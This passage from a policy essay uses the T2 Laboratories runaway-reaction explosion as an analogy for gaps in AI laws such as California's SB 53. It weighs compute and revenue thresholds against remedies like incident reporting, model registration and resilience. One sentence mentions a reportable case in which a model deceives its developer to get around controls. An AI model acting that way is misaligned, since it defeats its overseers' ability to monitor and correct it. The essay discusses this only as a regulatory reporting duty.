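The first step is only that such accidents can happen, and T2 is enough to establish it. In its T2 report, the CSB listed four earlier runaway reactions it had investigated, at Morton, Concept Sciences, MFG Chemical and Synthron. The five accidents killed 10 people and injured more than 200. All ten deaths happened at T2, Concept Sciences and Synthron, and none at the much larger Morton.

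The CSB chose which accidents to investigate, so these figures do not show that small firms are more dangerous. Small sites covered by EPA's rule had fewer accidents per site than large ones. How often small operators have accidents affects whether wider coverage is worth the cost, but not whether a severe accident is possible.

### The chemical rules were not aimed at large companies

The second step is false. T2 fell outside PSM and RMP because of its chemicals, and neither rule has a test of company size.

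The argument can be repaired by looking at how lawmakers write rules. They usually cannot measure danger directly, so they choose a stand-in that is easier to measure. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* examines what happens when a stand-in no longer serves the rule's purpose. The rule may miss some of its intended targets or cover things it was meant to exclude.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, banned countries from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that started on an orbital path but came down before completing an orbit, so it did not break the treaty. In 1992 the US Congress regulated digital audio recorders but exempted recordings stored on computer hard drives. That law was obsolete within six years. A court later decided that it did not apply to an early MP3 player, which copied its music from a hard drive.

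PSM's flash-point test failed at T2 in a similar way, because the danger there came from a runaway reaction, not from vapour catching fire. A better second step would be that *the chemical rules missed T2 because they relied on proxies for danger that did not track the hazard in its reactor*.

This version is true, but it supports a weaker conclusion. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* also gives the example of a 55 mph speed limit. Some people drive safely above it and others dangerously below it, but it is far easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to "drive safely". A rule can therefore miss some hazards and still be good, depending on how many it misses, how serious they are, and whether a better rule would be practical.

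### Compute and revenue as stand-ins for danger

The original second step describes AI laws better than chemical ones. California, New York and Illinois place most of their duties on large companies, and California's legislators did so deliberately. So the third step is partly right. AI rules do omit small developers, but not "in the same way" as the chemical rules omitted T2.

The repaired argument depends on whether revenue and training compute track danger. A regulator can tell from a company's revenue whether it can afford a safety team and lawyers, but can tell very little about what its model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised legislators to choose a threshold that matches their purpose. A revenue or staff limit makes sense for protecting startups, but the results of tests for dangerous abilities would be a better match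 for preventing misuse.

Governor Newsom had asked for this advice when he vetoed SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues warned him against general measures of company size, because small organisations such as the Chinese company DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, they added, could count as fairly small by number of employees. They also noted that a size limit alone could cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids this last problem by requiring a frontier model as well as high revenue.

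Training compute is a better stand-in for risk, because more compute has tended to produce more capable general-purpose models. However, Bommasani and colleagues concluded that it has limited power to predict risk, because different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute, and the amount does not show how many people will use a model or for what. They suggested using compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find companies that deserve a closer look. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that because people can repurpose a general-purpose model for many tasks, rules aimed at the model "may fail to track where risk actually arises".

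The compute threshold and the revenue test will also cover increasingly different sets of companies. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note on SB 1047, cites a projection that training a model with 10^26 FLOP would cost $31 million by 2029, down from about $155 million in 2024. By early 2025, Anthropic had trained Claude 3.7 with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP for a few tens of millions of dollars. As the price falls, smaller companies will be able to cross the compute threshold, but most will still have far less than $500 million in revenue. The revenue test will therefore determine more often whether a company needs a safety plan.

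For now, compute is probably a better guide to the danger of a general-purpose model than PSM's list was to reactive hazards. The list missed at least half of the accidents in the CSB's study, whereas the most capable AI models still come from a few developers that spend enormous amounts on compute. The comparison with T2 fits better for a small model trained on biological data, because its danger may have little to do with compute or revenue.

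### What "severe" means on each side

The fourth step is that small AI developers can cause "comparable harm", but it doesn't specify what the harm is comparable to. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Even if every injury at T2 had been serious, its 36 casualties would have been 15 short of the 51 needed to meet the casualty threshold.

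T2 was not unusually small for a chemical accident. The deadliest of the 167 accidents in the CSB's 2002 study killed 17 people, so none of them would meet California's definition of a catastrophe by deaths alone.

An earlier version of SB 53, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Legislators later halved that number, but the T2 accident would have fallen below either threshold.

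The argument therefore uses "severe" in two senses. If "severe" means about as bad as T2's accident, the first step is certainly true, and it is easy to imagine a small AI developer causing such an accident. But SB 53 does not require any company's safety plan to address harm on that scale, such as a model contributing to four deaths, so the gap is not specific to small developers.

If "severe harm" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, T2 does not prove that a small operator can cause it. The best-known chemical disaster above that threshold, at Bhopal, happened at a plant controlled by a large multinational. T2 is still some evidence that a small operator could cause such harm, because luck kept casualties down. A similar explosion on a busier afternoon could have hurt more than 50 people, though perhaps not seriously enough to meet California's definition.

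A chemical explosion also differs from an AI accident in that the energy in the vessel limits how far the blast can reach, however badly the company manages the reactor. The CSB estimated that the pressure from the T2 explosion was 1 pound per square inch at 511 feet and a quarter of that at 1,559 feet. An AI system that attacks other computers has no such physical limit, so a company with 12 employees could affect organisations around the world. But those organisations can often block an attack or repair their software, while the people working near T2 could do nothing to stop the blast.

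This makes harm above California's threshold more plausible for a small AI developer than for a small chemical plant, but does not show that such harm is likely. No small AI developer is known to have caused an accident on either scale. The best open-weight models are several months behind the frontier, so developers that use them may gain dangerous abilities soon after the largest companies do. The fourth step is best read as a reasonable worry about the near future.

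SB 53 does require reports of some smaller harms. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, a frontier developer must report a loss of control or a theft of model weights that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person.

### The repaired argument

With these corrections, the argument becomes:

1. A small operator can cause an accident that kills several people and injures its neighbours.
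2. The chemical rules missed T2 because their stand-ins for danger did not track its hazard.
3. AI rules rely on compute and revenue, which do not track every dangerous ability.
4. Some developers below the thresholds have such abilities, or may soon have them.
5. So AI rules probably leave some serious hazards without a specific preventive rule.
6. Lawmakers should extend a duty to these developers if it would prevent enough harm to justify its cost.

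This version of the argument relies much less on T2. T2 illustrates how a rule can miss a hazard, but it is not evidence of what AI models can do. Someone who doubts that small developers will have dangerous models can accept everything about T2 and still reject the conclusion.

The last step also needs a premise about cost, which the original argument left out. A gap in coverage is not enough to justify a rule, because nearly every safety rule leaves some risk uncovered. Suppose that a duty would cost a company c a year, that the company has a yearly chance p of causing a catastrophe with damage L, and that the duty would prevent a share e of such catastrophes. Extending the duty to that company is worthwhile if

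e × p × L > c.

Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 billion in damage and the duty would prevent a tenth of such catastrophes. If the duty cost a company $1 million a year, the company's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would have to be above 1% for the duty to be worth it. Few people would put the risk from a typical startup that high. If the duty cost $10,000 a year, a chance of more than 1 in 10,000 would be enough. These numbers are invented, but they show why the case for a few light duties is much stronger than the case for applying every duty to everyone. The calculation leaves out the regulator's own costs, which might be large if thousands of companies had to file reports.

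*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes narrower coverage, with a compute threshold that rises over time so that the rules do not slow down low-risk training runs. This would work well if the risk always came from the most advanced models, but a model that is dangerous today does not become safe because someone else has trained a larger one. The threshold should rise only if society has also become better at coping with the older model's abilities.

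The share of catastrophes that a duty prevents also depends on whether companies obey it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Journalists are more likely to watch a famous company than a startup with ten employees. Extending the law to small developers might therefore achieve less per company than the law does now.

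### Seven remedies tested on T2

A remedy for a coverage gap should have had at least some chance of preventing the accident that revealed the gap. The table applies this test to seven proposals. The test measures how well each would work when a company does not know its own hazard. A remedy that fails it could still be useful in AI.

| Remedy | Would it have caught T2? | Main cost of an AI version |
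|---|---|---|
| Lower size limit | No | Compliance work at many more companies |
| Hazard or capability trigger | Only if somebody had tested the mixture | Testing, and a reason to avoid it |
| General duty | One probably applied already | Legal uncertainty |
| Incident reporting by all | Possibly, if it included near misses | Staff to read the reports |
| Power to designate | Only if somebody had alerted the regulator | Expert staff, and uncertainty for startups |
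| Duties on suppliers | Possibly | Monitoring of customers |
| Free tools and training | Free guidance did not, but free testing might have | Public money |

### Size limits and hazard triggers

The chemical rules had no company size limit to lower, and a lower quantity threshold would not have brought T2 under PSM, because PSM did not cover the kind of mixture T2 used. In AI, a lower revenue threshold would bring in well-funded laboratories that already train frontier models but earn less than $500 million. It would still miss a biology company whose model is far below the compute threshold. If lawmakers lowered the compute threshold enough to include that company, they would also include many harmless companies.

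A hazard trigger looks more promising. New Jersey's starts at 100 calories per gram, and the CSB's test results allow a rough estimate for T2's mixture. In one sealed test, the normal recipe went from about 177°C, where the intended reaction began, to 661°C. In another, it reached 475°C. At about 0.5 calories per gram for each degree, those rises correspond to about 240 and 150 calories per gram, both well above New Jersey's threshold.

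New Jersey's rule also sets a blast-pressure threshold of 2.3 pounds per square inch at 100 metres. By the CSB's estimates, the T2 explosion produced a little under 2 pounds per square inch at that distance. The state's calculation starts from the total energy in the mixture, not all of which goes into a blast, so T2 might have been above or below the threshold.

But T2 would have had to know these numbers, and its own tests had stopped just short of the second reaction. If the law had left each company to assess its own mixtures, T2 would probably have concluded in good faith that it was exempt.

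Bommasani and colleagues describe a related problem with an earlier AI policy in New York, which let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. This led to widespread "null compliance". When a company publishes nothing, an outsider may be unable to tell whether it is breaking the rule or exempt from it. California seems to be aware of this problem, since Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists "external verifiability" among the factors the state has to consider when it reviews who is covered.

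A capability trigger for AI would require somebody to test for the capability. Developers may avoid testing if a bad result brings new duties, and even an honest developer can test for a capability and miss it. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* notes that OpenAI's testers failed to identify many capabilities of GPT-4 that emerged after its release. OpenAI had far more people for this testing than a startup would.

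One solution is to require tests for an activity that everyone can recognise. A law could have required a heat test from anyone about to run a new reaction in a vessel of more than, say, 100 litres, which T2 knew it was doing. An AI law could require a short set of tests from anyone who releases a general-purpose model, or a model trained on the genetic data of dangerous viruses. The rule would also cover some harmless projects, so the tests would need to be cheap.

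### A general duty of care

EPA's general duty clause probably already applied to T2, and the company still didn't do a hazard study. A general duty to be careful gives little guidance to a company that doesn't know what hazards it faces.

Steamboat regulation is another example. The US Steamboat Act of 1838 required "suitable" lifeboats without specifying how many, and left each inspector to decide what was safe. In July 1852 the steamboat *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson River while racing a competitor. It carried about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a new law 33 days later that specified the number of lifeboats, among many other things. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* attributes much of the first law's failure to its vagueness.

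AI developers already have something like a general duty through negligence law. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that US courts ask what practice would have been reasonable, not just what is common. A voluntary standard, such as the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can therefore carry some legal weight. That could help an injured person win a case against a careless developer, but it would do less to prevent the injury unless the developer had read the standard and understood how it applied to its own model.

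A general duty would cost the government little to write. A small company's cost would depend on how much it paid lawyers to find out what the duty meant. Clear examples of acceptable behaviour would reduce that cost, but adding detail to the examples would make the duty more like an ordinary rule, with its own gaps.

### Reporting, designation and registration

Three of T2's first ten batches got much hotter than expected. If a rule had required T2 to report them, someone outside the company would have had a warning more than three years before the explosion. An experienced chemist reading the reports might have asked why the company kept changing the recipe and whether it had tested the reaction at higher temperatures.

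This would have worked only if the duty included near misses, because nobody was hurt in those batches. T2 would also have had to recognise them as worth reporting, but it treated them as problems that its operators could manage. A precise definition of what to report, such as any batch that needed emergency cooling, would have helped. T2 might still have forgotten or ignored the duty, just as it left its toxic product out of its annual reports.

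Bommasani and colleagues favour reporting partly because regulators do not have to predict every hazard. A company also has nothing to report until something goes wrong, so the duty puts little burden on a careful startup. They warn that people often fail to file mandatory reports, for example about bad reactions to vaccines, and that too many trivial reports can make the important ones hard to find. They recommend starting with a narrow list of events and expanding it later. The US aviation system encourages people to report by keeping their reports confidential.

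The government would pay more than the developers. The US cybersecurity agency's system for mandatory cyber incident reports is estimated to cost several billion dollars over ten years. A system for AI accidents would presumably be much smaller, but it would still need staff who could tell a serious warning from a routine fault.

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The duty does not cover developers whose training runs stay below 10^26 FLOP. The EU requires serious incident reports only for models with systemic risk, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the value of this requirement depends entirely on how regulators define "serious incident". Extending a narrow reporting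 duty to every developer that releases a model or runs AI agents would be one of the least burdensome ways to learn whether small developers are having accidents.

Reports would also make a power to designate more useful. A regulator with that power could have designated T2's process as dangerous and applied PSM to it, but no regulator knew enough to do so.

The same power could work better in AI, because outsiders can test a model once its developer releases it. British and American government testers both published evaluations of GLM-5.2 the month after its release. Nobody could have examined T2's reactor without entering the plant. This advantage disappears if a company uses a dangerous model only internally. Designation would cost most startups nothing, though they might worry that a regulator could impose new duties on them at short notice.

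*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a register of AI models, which would deal with the regulator's ignorance more directly. Developers would tell the government how they trained a model, what tests they had run, and what they knew about its abilities and risks. They would not have to meet any safety standard. Hadfield wants registration to take little work for developers "large or small", but when Hadfield and two colleagues first proposed the register in 2023, they set the threshold just above the largest model then available. They chose that level because governments could not see what companies were doing beyond it, not because they thought the risk began there.

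Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, as employers check that a new worker may legally work in the country. If T2 had faced such a rule, the distributor that bought its additive would have had a reason to ask about T2's paperwork. A truthful entry would have listed 110 successful laboratory batches, and only a reader with the right training would have thought to ask what happened at higher temperatures.

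### Suppliers and free tools

T2's suppliers were in a good position to ask questions. Each batch used a pallet of four drums of sodium, and by late 2007 T2 was using about three pallets a week. If the law had required sodium suppliers to see a hazard study before selling to a new manufacturer, T2 might finally have done one. A supplier could have asked for the study without understanding the reaction.

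It could also have become a formality. Sodium is best known for reacting violently with water, so a supplier might have accepted a study that covered water and ignored the solvent.

SB 1047 would have imposed duties on auditors and suppliers of computing power, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 and New York's act apply only to developers. Duties on suppliers would burden small developers less, because a few large cloud companies and model providers would do most of the compliance work. These duties would not help with models that people download and run on their own computers.

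CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* reports that rules for computing infrastructure could usefully complement rules for developers, but recommends writing them carefully to avoid bad incentives. For example, a customer might move to a foreign cloud company to avoid questions, or a supplier might refuse all biology customers because checking them was too expensive.

Free guidance was already available to T2. Britain's Health and Safety Executive had published a guide in 2000 that discussed how a process could run without trouble in the laboratory and then become dangerous at full scale. By 2009, the CSB could also cite a free online handbook on reactive hazards and government web pages with screening tools. But a company that doesn't suspect a problem has no reason to look for such material. MFG Chemical did search the literature before its 2004 accident, but it was looking for patent restrictions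 and overlooked readily available warnings about the reaction.

Free testing might have helped more than free reading material, because subsidised screening for small manufacturers could have revealed the second reaction even if T2's owners did not know what to look for. Somebody would still have had to persuade them to send in a sample. Requiring a test before scaling up, and providing it free, would have addressed both the owners' ignorance and the cost.

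Governments could offer small AI developers the same combination, using tests that their AI institutes have already written. Large developers could contribute too. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position* that the law require large laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their best models. Outside researchers could study these to develop safety methods that everybody could use. The large laboratories would bear most of the cost. But they would distil the analogs from their most powerful models, so a badly designed requirement could also give small companies some of the abilities that worry regulators.

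### Resilience and the need to find the developer

All seven remedies try to influence the company that creates the risk or its suppliers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) recommend putting more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they think resilience, "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risk, should become central.

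This approach largely avoids the question of which developers to cover. A hospital that has patched its software and kept offline copies of its records is safer from an AI-assisted attack whether the model came from a large developer or a small one. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds that safeguards inside models are neither mandatory nor failsafe, and that people can cheaply remove them from some models. Defences outside the model still work after those safeguards are removed.

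Keeping factories away from houses protects people from hazards that no planner has thought of. At T2, this protection did not depend on anyone understanding the reaction. The company's first site was in a part of downtown Jacksonville that mixed industry with housing, but it built the reactor in an area zoned for heavy industry. An equally large explosion downtown could have killed people in their homes.

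The distance did not protect everyone, and resilience still requires information. Firefighters had prepared for sodium because T2 had reported it, but they learned about the toxic additive only on the day of the accident. People defending computers or hospitals against AI-assisted attacks likewise need to know what models can now do, and much of that knowledge comes from developers. Resilience therefore reduces the need to identify every dangerous company in advance, but some of them still need to report what they find.

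If a careless startup releases a dangerous model, thousands of schools, hospitals and small businesses that did not create the danger may have to pay to protect themselves. Many of them have less money than the startup's investors. Some defences, such as factories that can quickly produce a new vaccine, also take years to build.

Resilience is less clearly the most neglected defence than it was a year or two ago. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observed that many approaches to AI risk concentrated on finding harmful capabilities and controlling how developers build and release them. Woollaston (2026) reported in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that by September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. That is a very large sum for a neglected field, but committed money has not necessarily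 been spent, and it will not automatically reach the small hospitals and local governments that find it hardest to protect themselves.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want resilience to be part of "a broad portfolio of defenses", not a replacement for the rest. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report that recommended incident reporting and more transparency from developers. Zoning protected some of T2's potential victims. It could not protect the two men in the control room, 50 feet from the reactor, but a test of the reaction might have saved them.
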